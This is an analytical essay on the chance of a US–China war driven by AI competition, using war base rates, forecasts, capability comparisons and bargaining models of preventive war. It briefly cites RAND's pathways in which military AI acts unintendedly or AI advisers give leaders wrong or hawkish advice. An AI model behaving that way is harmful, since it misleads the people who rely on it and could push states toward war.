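# Whether the United States and China Are Likely to Go to War over Advanced AI

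## What a war over AI would be, and where the two countries stand

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Both have nuclear weapons, they disagree about Taiwan and about military power in the western Pacific, and they have fought each other once, in Korea, from 1950 to 1953. They now also compete over AI, and some people believe that the first country to build a much stronger AI could dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of such a race: war, losing the race, and losing control of the AI.

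A war over AI is an armed conflict between the United States and China that would not have happened without their competition in AI. This definition still needs to specify how much fighting counts as a war and which conflicts count as depending on that competition.

### How much fighting makes a war

Most statistical research on war relies on a threshold from the Correlates of War Project, an academic catalogue of wars since 1816. Sarkees traces it to the project's founders, David Singer and Mel Small, in *The COW Typology of War*. They defined war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. They set no minimum length, but both sides have to fight, and only military deaths count.

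For two states to be at war with each other, the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* also requires each to have lost at least 100 people in battle against the other or sent at least 1,000 troops into those battles. If China invaded Taiwan and the United States sent only weapons, tens of thousands of people could die without the United States and China being at war by this definition.

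A range of hostile acts falls below the threshold. Gibler and Miller (2023) catalogue "militarized interstate events", meaning threats, displays and uses of force by one state against another, and code sustained battles separately. A naval clash that sinks a destroyer with 200 sailors aboard is a use of force, and so is a single missile strike on a data centre. Neither is a war unless the other side fights back and the deaths pass 1,000. Espionage, such as copying a rival's AI model, involves no force. Covert sabotage, such as using malware to ruin a rival's training run, can do enormous damage but does not count as war without combat between armed forces.

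The threshold gives odd results in some cases. A strike that killed 3,000 engineers and drew no reply would not count as war, because the dead were civilians and only one side fought. But a fixed threshold makes it possible to compare forecasts with the historical record, and smaller events still matter because they could start a war.

### Three ways AI can come into a war

AI competition can directly cause a war that would not otherwise happen. In a hypothetical case, one government learns that the other is about to finish a system it expects to be overwhelmingly powerful, and bombs the data centres where the system is running. The other government then retaliates against the attacker's bases. Nothing like this has ever happened.

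AI can also be a weapon in a war about something else. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 over territory and over Ukraine's ties to the West. AI has since changed how both armies fight, through drones whose software recognises and follows targets.

A war about something else that AI competition makes more likely is an awkward case. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a simulation exercise whose twelve players included former officials and AI researchers. The team playing the United States cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The ruling illustrates how competition over AI could turn the much older dispute over Taiwan into a war. It isn't evidence of how strong that effect is, because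 it came from a moderator in a game whose designers already expect powerful and dangerous AI soon.

Some wars over Taiwan would count as wars over AI and some wouldn't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a war over Taiwan in some period is 4 percent without AI competition and 5 percent with it. If the competition never prevents a war that would otherwise have happened, it causes (5 − 4)/5, or one in five, of such wars. Nobody could say afterwards with much confidence whether it had caused a particular war. The chance of *any* war between the two countries while they race is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a war over AI, and possibly a very loose one.

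### What each side might fear

Two loosely defined kinds of AI come up constantly in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates since then give much earlier dates, and a few writers think AGI already exists.

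The step from AGI to superintelligence could be slow enough for states to adjust, or it could be fast if AI systems that do AI research build successors that are better at it, which then build better ones still. Researchers call this process an intelligence explosion. It matters for war because it could turn one state's modest lead into a decisive advantage before the other could catch up. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on the other without unacceptable losses.

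A government that feared this might attack first, either preventively, to stop its rival from becoming stronger later, or preemptively, because it believed the rival was about to strike. Bombing a data centre because of what its AI might make possible in three years is preventive, while bombing missile launchers because satellite pictures seem to show crews preparing to fire is preemptive. A very fast intelligence explosion would make the two feel alike to the people deciding, since the deadline might be days away in either case, but attacking a rival that is only training a model would still be preventive.

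Second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack, weighs against both. States get it by putting some of their nuclear weapons where an enemy can't reliably destroy them, mainly in submarines and on mobile launchers. As long as both countries have it, neither can disarm the other, and any large war between them risks national destruction.

### The position in late 2026

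American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones, probably by six months to a year, though estimates depend a lot on who measures the gap and how.

The longest-running comparison is an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In written testimony to a congressional committee the same month, Kyle Chan put the gap at "several months or more".

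On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which overstated the evidence. On a broader index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A week later the British and American government testers published a less flattering result, and it concerns hacking, which is closer to military use than most benchmarks are. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of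 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models managed it on 20 on average. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so these scores say more about the order of the models than about what any of them could do to a real army.)

By December, American models looked ahead again. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?"), a column by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026), reports the latest Artificial Analysis ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon have 62 each, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. Part of Kimi's drop comes from a change in the test. On the previous version of the index, the same model scored 55 and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At the end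 of October, the firm added harder tasks in software engineering and science, with more questions that developers can't see in advance. Qi thinks the new test is fairer because the best models now differ in how well they handle long independent work, and that seems right.

Some news reports give a much smaller gap. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent as late as October. These are differences in scores, and a few percent can represent a few weeks of progress or a year. The lag in months and the hacking results are more useful for a question about war. They point to a real American lead, which the December ranking suggests has grown since the summer.

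The gap in computing capacity is far wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers at most a fifth of the world's capacity. The gap is larger still in the computing used to train individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. That is roughly 33 times as many as its estimate of 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released that September. Epoch AI marks both estimates as speculative, and the ratio may well have changed since. The Next Web puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures leave out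 Chinese state spending.

More computing power doesn't always produce a more capable model, however. Epoch AI's table also lists Grok 3, from February 2025, at 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from that November, at 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Chinese model used about one eightieth of the computation and scored higher, 145 against 139. It came nine months later, after methods had improved. So a country with far fewer chips can stay within months of the leader as long as good methods spread. If they stop spreading, or if AI research comes to depend mainly on how many AI systems a country can run at once to do the research, the difference in chips could matter much more.

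The US military stockpile has about six times as many nuclear warheads as China's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700, excluding 1,477 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and China had about 600. The US Defense Department expects China's arsenal to pass 1,000 by 2030. Six hundred warheads are plenty to destroy a country, so the ratio matters less than how many would survive an attack. If a first strike destroyed 95% of either country's warheads, China would have 30 left and the United States 185. China's ability to strike back is therefore less secure, and Beijing has more reason to worry about any technology that might help an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers.

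### Routes from competition to war

There are six main ways in which this competition could end in war, and more than one could operate at once.

- Fear of decline: the state that is falling behind attacks while it still can, because it expects to be at its rival's mercy later.
- Opportunism after winning: the state that gains a decisive advantage uses force itself, because victory has become cheap.
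- Misjudgement of strength: each side enters a confrontation expecting to win, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.
- Escalation from sabotage: a cyberattack or a strike on an AI project brings retaliation, which brings more.
- Taiwan: the race raises the value of an island that makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and so makes an existing dispute more dangerous.
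- False alarm: faster and more automated military systems leave people too little time to find out that a warning is mistaken.

Rendall and colleagues discuss most of these and give reasons to doubt the first. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and either country seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a preventive war would be most likely if one country could clearly see an intelligence explosion under way in the other.

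As of late 2026, China is behind the United States in AI models and further behind in chips, so if fear of decline led to war, China would be the one to attack. It would be attacking a country with six times as many nuclear warheads. If the motive were opportunism, the United States would attack, and it would have to be confident of destroying or stopping nearly all of China's roughly 600 warheads.

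## What base rates and forecasts say about the chance of war

Before weighing any of these routes, it helps to know how often great powers have gone to war in comparable past periods. This base rate is a starting estimate to adjust for whatever is new about AI.

### How often great powers have fought

The base rate depends heavily on which wars are counted. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found an average of two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2 percent chance in any one year. Systemic wars are the very large ones that pull in most of the leading powers.

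A wider count takes every war with great powers on opposite sides. Since 1815 there have been about nine: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Austria against Prussia in 1866, France against Prussia in 1870, Russia against Japan in 1904, the First World War, the Soviet–Japanese border battles of 1939, the Second World War and Korea. (Historians could argue over one or two of these, since Japan's standing in 1904 and China's in 1950 are both debatable.)

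No two great powers have fought each other directly in the 73 years since the Korean War ended in 1953. The longest earlier gap on the list, from 1815 to the Crimean War, was just under 40 years.

### From the record to a probability

Suppose someone knew only that 73 years had passed without such a war. One standard method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every yearly chance of war from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of 73 years in a row without a war is (1 − p)<sup>73</sup>. Averaged over all values of p, that is 1/74, and the same average for 83 years is 1/84. So, given that the first 73 years passed without a war, the chance that the next ten will too is (1/84) ÷ (1/74), or 74/84. That leaves a 10/84 chance, or about 12 percent, of at least one war in those ten years.

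That figure covers a war between any two great powers, and it moves a lot with the starting assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one great-power war in ten years |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior, counting from 1953 | 12% |
| Uniform prior, counting from 1945 (leaving Korea out) | 11% |
| Uniform prior, counting from the end of the Cold War in 1991 | 22% |
| Prior with more weight on yearly chances near zero (the Jeffreys prior), counting from 1953 | 6% |
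| Constant 2 percent a year, Braumoeller's long-run rate | 18% |
| Uniform prior, nine wars in the 211 years from 1816 to 2026 | 38% |

The 1991 row is high only because it is based on 35 years without war instead of 73. The last row is surely too high, because it gives the 1850s and 1860s the same weight as the nuclear age. The uniform prior is an odd starting point, because it assumes a 50% chance of war next year before any evidence is considered.

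The method also gives inconsistent results when applied to particular pairs of countries. The United States and China last fought in 1953, so the same formula gives 12 percent for those two alone. Giving 12 percent to each of the three pairs among the United States, China and Russia would imply about a 32 percent chance of war between at least one pair, if the three risks were independent. The method can't be right both for each pair and for all of them together. It shows little more than that the answer is probably between a few percent and 20 percent.

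### Whether the long peace is a real change

A better estimate depends on whether great-power war has become less likely or the world has just been lucky. Scholars call the decades since 1945 the long peace and have argued for years about which of these explains it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a real change in the rate of war in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Based on the rate of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945, he put the chance of a 65-year stretch with only one such war, Korea, at one in a thousand. Braumoeller did what looks like the same calculation but, assuming a 2 percent annual chance of war, found that seven decades of peace would happen by luck 24 percent of the time.

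The two estimates differ because they count different wars. If wars occur at random, Pinker's one in a thousand requires about nine expected wars in 65 years, or 14 a century, while Braumoeller assumes two a century. Pinker's rate includes every war with great powers on both sides, many of them in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Braumoeller's includes only the largest wars. Pinker's wider category is more relevant here because a war between the United States and China could kill tens of thousands of people without becoming a world war. If we instead count the nine wars since 1815, the rate from 1816 to 1953 implies a chance of just under 1 percent that none would occur in the following 73 years. Wars come in clusters, so the true chance is higher, but the long peace still looks surprising, as it does on Pinker's count.

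The most careful statistical test on the other side is by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, who first published it in 2018 and presented it again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019). It uses the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War catalogue. For each war, the data give the start date and the number of battle deaths, according to a University of Oslo page.

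Clauset started from an old proposal by the scientist Lewis Fry Richardson that new wars begin at random at a constant rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which huge wars are rare but much less rare than intuition suggests. Both ideas fit the 95 wars. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and among the larger wars, those above a given death toll are only about three and a half times as common as those above ten times that toll.

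Because war sizes vary so much, long quiet stretches turn up by chance. Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset wrote that this long peace "has simply balanced the books" after the world wars (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). To test whether chance could explain the slowdown, Clauset kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11 percent contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939.

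Clauset also calculated that the present pattern would have to last at least another 100 years before it could be distinguished from chance. Even if there were no large wars anywhere, it would take only a few decades less. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset said that a model that included who fought whom, where and why might reduce that time.

That last point limits what we can infer from the test about the United States and China. Most of the 95 wars were not between great powers, and none of the states in the earlier ones had nuclear weapons. The risk of war among nuclear powers could have halved, and data like these could easily fail to show it. Clauset accepts that some change may have happened and concludes only that it wasn't dramatic for wars in general. If nothing has changed, though, there is a 43 percent chance in any hundred years of a war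 with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

Braumoeller reached similar conclusions with different tools. If the chance of a systemic war is 2 percent a year, it would take about 150 years without one before the probability of such a long peace fell below 5 percent, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Braumoeller also objects to measuring war by deaths per head of world population, one of Pinker's main measures, because population has grown so fast that dividing by it makes almost any series fall. Clauset also objects, noting that this measure implies that doubling the population of Canada would change how deadly a war in Yemen is. The objection is fair if the question is how war-prone states are, but it has less force if the question is how likely a random person is to die in battle. Some statisticians who do divide by population reject the hypothesis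 of no change.

Braumoeller's other evidence concerns how often states start conflicts. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate, leaving aside the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half, so the Cold War was hardly peaceful by this measure. But the catalogue behind the figure lists only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, because before 1920 a state had to have diplomatic missions from Britain and France to qualify. The figure therefore partly compares a calm Europe after Napoleon with the whole world in the late twentieth century. The Mershon Center also reports Braumoeller's finding that any apparent decline in how deadly wars are once they start is within the normal range of variation.

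There have been too few great-power wars to settle this argument, but both views can be given some weight. Suppose the yearly chance of a great-power war is either still 2 percent or has dropped to 0.5 percent, and that the two looked equally plausible before anyone saw the record after 1953. The chance of 73 years without such a war is 23 percent at the higher rate and 69 percent at the lower, so the record favours the lower rate by about three to one. That makes the lower rate about 75 percent likely. The chance of war over the next ten years is 18 percent at the higher rate and 5 percent at the lower, which gives a weighted average of about 8 percent. The 0.5 percent is a guess, and a different guess would change the answer, but 8 percent seems a more sensible starting point than 12 for any pair of great powers.

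### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can account for things that a base rate leaves out, such as Taiwan. The largest set of forecasts comes from Metaculus, a site that combines probabilities assigned by volunteers. In a copy from December 2024, the combined forecast for *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) was 9 percent, with 433 forecasters and the middle half of forecasts between 5 and 20 percent. By mid-November 2025, it was 15 percent, with 575 forecasters.

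The rise from 9 to 15 percent is bigger than it looks, because there was a year less until the deadline. Spread evenly over the time left, 9 percent is about 0.9 percent a year, and 15 percent is about 1.8 percent. The higher rate is more than double the rate in the 8 percent estimate above, and it applies to only one pair of countries, while the base rate covered all countries.

Other Metaculus questions from the same date are useful mainly as a check.

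| Question | Forecast, November 2025 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | 15% | 575 |
| US–China war before 2050 | 15% | 60 |
| Active warfare between the United States and China before 2027 | 2.5% | 294 |
| Nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan before 2035 | 1.5% | 28 |

The short-term forecast is roughly consistent with the long-term one, since 2.5 percent over 13 or 14 months is a little over 2 percent a year. The 2050 forecast is not consistent with them. Taken literally, the first two rows mean that there is no chance of a war starting between 2035 and 2049, which is implausible. Different people answered the two questions, and the second group was much smaller, so either number could easily be off by several percentage points. The nuclear forecast, which comes from only 28 people, suggests that about one US–China war in ten would go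 nuclear.

Most of the risk these forecasters see seems to come from Taiwan. Another pair of forecasts on the site put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion within ten years at 25 percent, and the chance that the United States would respond with military force if China invaded before 2035 at 65 percent. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 percent chance that China invades and the United States responds with force. The dates don't line up exactly, and a military response could stop short of war, but this scenario alone accounts for about all of the 15 percent.

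American officials are calmer about the near term. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported on October 1 that they thought an invasion was unlikely before 2028. They pointed to delays in China's military preparations, which anti-corruption purges have made worse, and to Beijing's hope that Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a friendlier government. If the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again, China may consider force. On that view, the danger is low for about a year and then rises, so spreading a forecast evenly over the years up to 2035, as above, understates the risk in the later years.

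Forecasts of war between great powers in general vary even more. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide from a careers charity, describes the chance of a great-power war this century as significant. Its author has put the chance of direct conflict between great powers before 2050 at 30 to 40 percent, or roughly 1.3 to 2 percent a year. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 23.5 percent for the rest of the century, about a third of a percent a year. These yearly rates differ by a factor of four or more, even though the forecasters all take forecasting seriously and read much of the same research.

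These numbers differ partly because they define conflict differently. In 2026 a prediction market, where traders bet money on outcomes, implied about a 6 percent chance of a US–China "military clash" before 2027. A clash can be one exchange of fire at sea, so one would expect a higher number than the 2.5 percent for active warfare. The forecasts also cover different lengths of time, and people are bad at adjusting for that, as the two identical 15 percents suggest. Forecasters also get little feedback on long-range questions. Someone who says 15 percent when the right answer is 5 will not find out before 2035, and probably not even then, since no war is the more likely outcome either way.

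Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans think a world war within five years is likely, as do 43 percent of people in Britain and France and 40 percent in Germany. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so someone who thinks the chance is 55 percent counts the same as someone who is certain. Even so, nearly half of Americans seem to think a world war is likely, while forecasters, who have at least considered the base rate, put the chance far lower.

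A roughly 5 to 15 percent chance of war between the United States and China over the next ten years seems reasonable. The high end reflects the Metaculus crowd forecast without adjustment, and the low end is lower because forecasters may overrate the chance of dramatic events.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* is the best-known attempt to judge how AI affects the chance of war. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, of the think tank RAND, published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2025. As RAND summarises it, three of the six pathways involve a deliberate choice to attack for gain or out of fear. AI could shift the balance of power and tempt the stronger side to attack, frighten the weaker side into a preventive war, or reduce the casualties and expense of aggression. In the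 fourth, AI causes economic and social upheaval at home and leaders look for a distraction abroad. The other two involve errors, in which military AI does something nobody intended or AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

Burdette and colleagues think none of these pathways is likely to trigger a major war directly. Nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, which matters mostly for the first three pathways, including preventive war. Human oversight and crisis-management channels limit the damage from accidents and bad advice. Leaders have also tended to manage crises rather than escalate them. This makes a war of distraction less likely too, because a leader who wants a crisis to distract the public can usually stop before it becomes a war.

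This reading of the record is sensible but has two gaps. The restraints have worked while no government expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage within months, so their past success is weaker evidence about what would happen if one did. The list of pathways also has no separate entry for Taiwan or for sabotage of AI projects. An AI race that made an invasion of Taiwan somewhat more likely would add to the risk of war without "directly" triggering one.

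The six pathways also include wars that are not over AI. A government that started a war to distract voters from mass unemployment might have done the same if no other country had been building AI. A war that began with an autonomous weapon accident counts only if competition with the rival led to the weapon being deployed too early. Preventive war fits the definition best, because the motive is fear of a rival's AI.

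Forecasting a war over AI requires estimating both the chance of any US–China war and AI's share of that chance. The earlier comparison of the Taiwan risk with and without AI competition can be extended to the whole risk. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of war before 2035 is 15 percent, with 12 points from Taiwan and 3 from everything else. Suppose also that without AI competition, Taiwan would contribute 10 points and everything else 2. The total would then be 12 percent, so AI competition accounts for 3 of the 15 points, or 20 percent of the risk. Breaking the risk up this way makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two people could both estimate 15 percent while one thinks AI competition hardly affects the Taiwan risk and the other thinks it accounts for half of it.

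None of the forecasts above estimates how much of the risk of war comes from AI. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus asked experienced forecasters about AI and nuclear weapons in the US–China relationship, but the questions concerned how likely various confidence-building measures (steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding) were to succeed. A LessWrong post, *Great power conflict*, does address AI's share of the risk, with a guess that a catastrophic great-power war in 2030 or 2040 would "probably" be caused, "directly or indirectly", by AI and emerging technology. The post is now labelled as no longer endorsed by its author.

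The obvious way to estimate how a particular development would affect the chance of war is to ask a conditional question. In *US-China war before 2035?*, the Metaculus user will_aldred asked forecasters for the chance of war depending on whether the United States deploys a nuclear-armed cruise missile at sea by 2030. Six forecasters gave a 10 percent chance of war if it does and 4 percent if it doesn't. Somebody could ask the same question about, for example, a verified agreement between the two governments to limit the training of the most powerful AI models.

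The answers would be hard to interpret, though. Few people think that one type of missile more than doubles the risk of war. If the United States deploys it, relations with China are probably already worse, and those bad relations account for most of the added risk. Forecasts that assume an AI agreement would have the same problem. Governments would be more likely to sign one if they were already getting along, so the drop in the forecast would overstate how much of the danger came from AI. Forecasters would have to estimate the effect of the AI competition with everything else about the relationship held fixed, and no later event could show whether they were right.

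The rise from 9 to 15 percent on Metaculus isn't clear evidence that AI makes war more likely either. AI advanced quickly during those eleven months, but the two governments also had disputes over tariffs and Taiwan.

With the chance of any US–China war in the next ten years at 5 to 15 percent, the chance of a war over AI would be 0.25 to 0.75 percent if AI accounted for 5 percent of that risk, and 2 to 6 percent if it accounted for 40 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about AI's share of the risk, which depends on how governments behave when they expect a rival to pull ahead.

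## Why a coming shift in power can lead to preventive war

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead can attack or negotiate. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that can foresee roughly how it would end could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to do this, and much of the later theory of preventive war builds on the answers.

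### The bargain that should exist

Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they "go to war" instead, each pays $20 and has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning works for states. Let the disputed stake be worth 1, let p be state A's chance of winning a war against state B, and let the war cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from fighting, so it prefers any peaceful share larger than that. B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, so it prefers peace if A's share is below p + c<sub>B</sub>. The shares between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> form the bargaining range, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in the $100 example. Because war always costs something, this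 range exists whenever the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide the stake.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own forces and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. If both people in the example felt sure of winning, each would expect $80 from war, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Talking may not help, because a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong state could ruin its war plans by revealing them to prove its strength.

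Another possible reason is that the stake is indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon doubts that this matters much, since states can add money or other issues to a deal, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that two states could always replace a war with a lottery that has the same odds and destroys nothing. The obstacle is trust, because the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

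The remaining reason, the commitment problem, is the one that leads to preventive war. A rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength, so a peaceful bargain may not hold even if neither side lies or misjudges the situation. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this problem to superintelligence. A country would much rather share in the wealth from a rival's superintelligence than risk a nuclear war if it could trust the rival's promise to share. But a rival with a decisive advantage could break that promise without being punished.

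### How a shift in power removes the bargain

Fearon's model of preventive war has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, which divide a stake worth 1 every year. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war gets the whole stake in every year from then on. The other symbols are:

- p<sub>1</sub>, A's chance of winning a war this year
- p<sub>2</sub>, A's higher chance of winning from next year onwards
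- c, the one-off cost of war to B
- δ (delta), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff one year away; a stake of 1 every year is then worth 1/(1 − δ) today

If B attacks now, it can expect (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c.

If B waits, A will be stronger next year and will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. A will leave B exactly what B would then expect from fighting, which is (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c. A can make B a better offer this year, but it can give up at most this year's entire stake, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c] to B.

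Attacking beats waiting when the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms gives Fearon's condition:

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)²

The left side measures the coming shift in power, and the right side measures the harm war would do to B. If the shift is large enough, A can't make up for B's later losses even by conceding everything this year. A would be willing to promise moderation, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise. B may have reason to attack even if it doesn't fear an invasion. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

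Suppose that δ is 0.9, so that a stake of 1 per year is worth 10 in total, and that A's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.95. The condition becomes 0.355 > 0.01c, so B would attack at any cost below 35.5. That is absurd, because the entire stake is worth only 10. The formula goes wrong here because it lets A demand more than the whole stake. At c = 4, for example, A would demand 1.35 per year out of a stake of 1.

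The answer is more sensible if no share can fall below zero. For any c above 0.5, A then takes the whole stake from next year on, so waiting is worth 1 to B and attacking is worth 5 − c. B therefore attacks only if war costs it less than 4, or 40 percent of the value of the whole future.

All of this assumes B is certain the shift is coming. If the shift has only a 20 percent chance of happening, and A's chance of winning otherwise stays at 0.5, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × (5 − c), and the threshold falls to about 1.4.

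| Chance that the shift happens | B attacks only if war costs it less than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 1.4 |
| 10% | B never attacks |

At 10 percent, B would wait even if war did it no harm, because A is offering it all of this year's stake and will probably be no stronger next year. Doubt about AGI should therefore make governments much less willing to fight. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical Risks in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence") notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do might either discourage leaders from taking great risks or make the pressure to act especially powerful. The table covers only leaders who weigh the odds calmly. A leader who planned for the worst case would act as if the first row applied.

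### What nuclear retaliation does to the cost

If the rival has nuclear weapons, c depends mostly on the chance that the war goes nuclear. Suppose, for illustration, that a conventional war would cost B 1 unit and nuclear retaliation would cost it 100 units, ten times the value of everything in dispute. Each percentage point of nuclear risk then adds 1 unit to the expected cost. If B is certain that the shift is coming, it attacks only if it believes the risk of nuclear retaliation is below 3 percent. If it thinks the shift has a 20 percent chance of happening, it attacks only if it believes the risk is below about 0.4 percent. It is hard to imagine a general staff assuring its leaders that the risk in a full-scale war between the United States and China would be below either threshold. It might give that assurance, rightly or wrongly, about a small strike on a few buildings.

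But Fearon's c is the cost of war relative to the stakes. A government that expected losing the AI race to end its state would place a far higher value on those stakes, so the same nuclear risk would mean a smaller c.

Nuclear weapons also protect the declining state after the shift. Fearon points out that if B could commit itself to fighting next year rather than giving in, its bargaining power wouldn't fall and it would have no need to attack now. Second-strike capability makes B's threat to fight believable, at least when a demand endangers its survival. So as long as B expects to keep that capability, it has less to gain from a preventive war as well as more to lose. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to take that capability away, partly because states can cut nuclear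 command systems off from outside networks.

### Speed, rank and the depth of decline

In the worked example, the threshold would still be 4 if A's chance of winning rose to only 0.6 instead of 0.95. When war is that damaging, B is so reluctant to fight that A can take nearly everything even with a slight edge, because A makes all the offers.

In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fraction d of the stake. If both states care a great deal about the future, they fight when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning. A rise from 0.5 to 0.95 then leads to war only if war would destroy less than about 31 percent of the stake, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 only if it would destroy less than about 9 percent. In this version, the size of the shift affects whether the states fight, which seems closer to how governments behave.

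Powell finds one general rule behind both versions: bargaining fails when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. A state that rises in a single year has far less time to make concessions to its worried rival than one that rises over thirty years. An intelligence explosion would be close to the worst case for bargaining. Powell shows that preemptive war follows the same logic, because a state that holds its fire gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is also a sudden shift in power.

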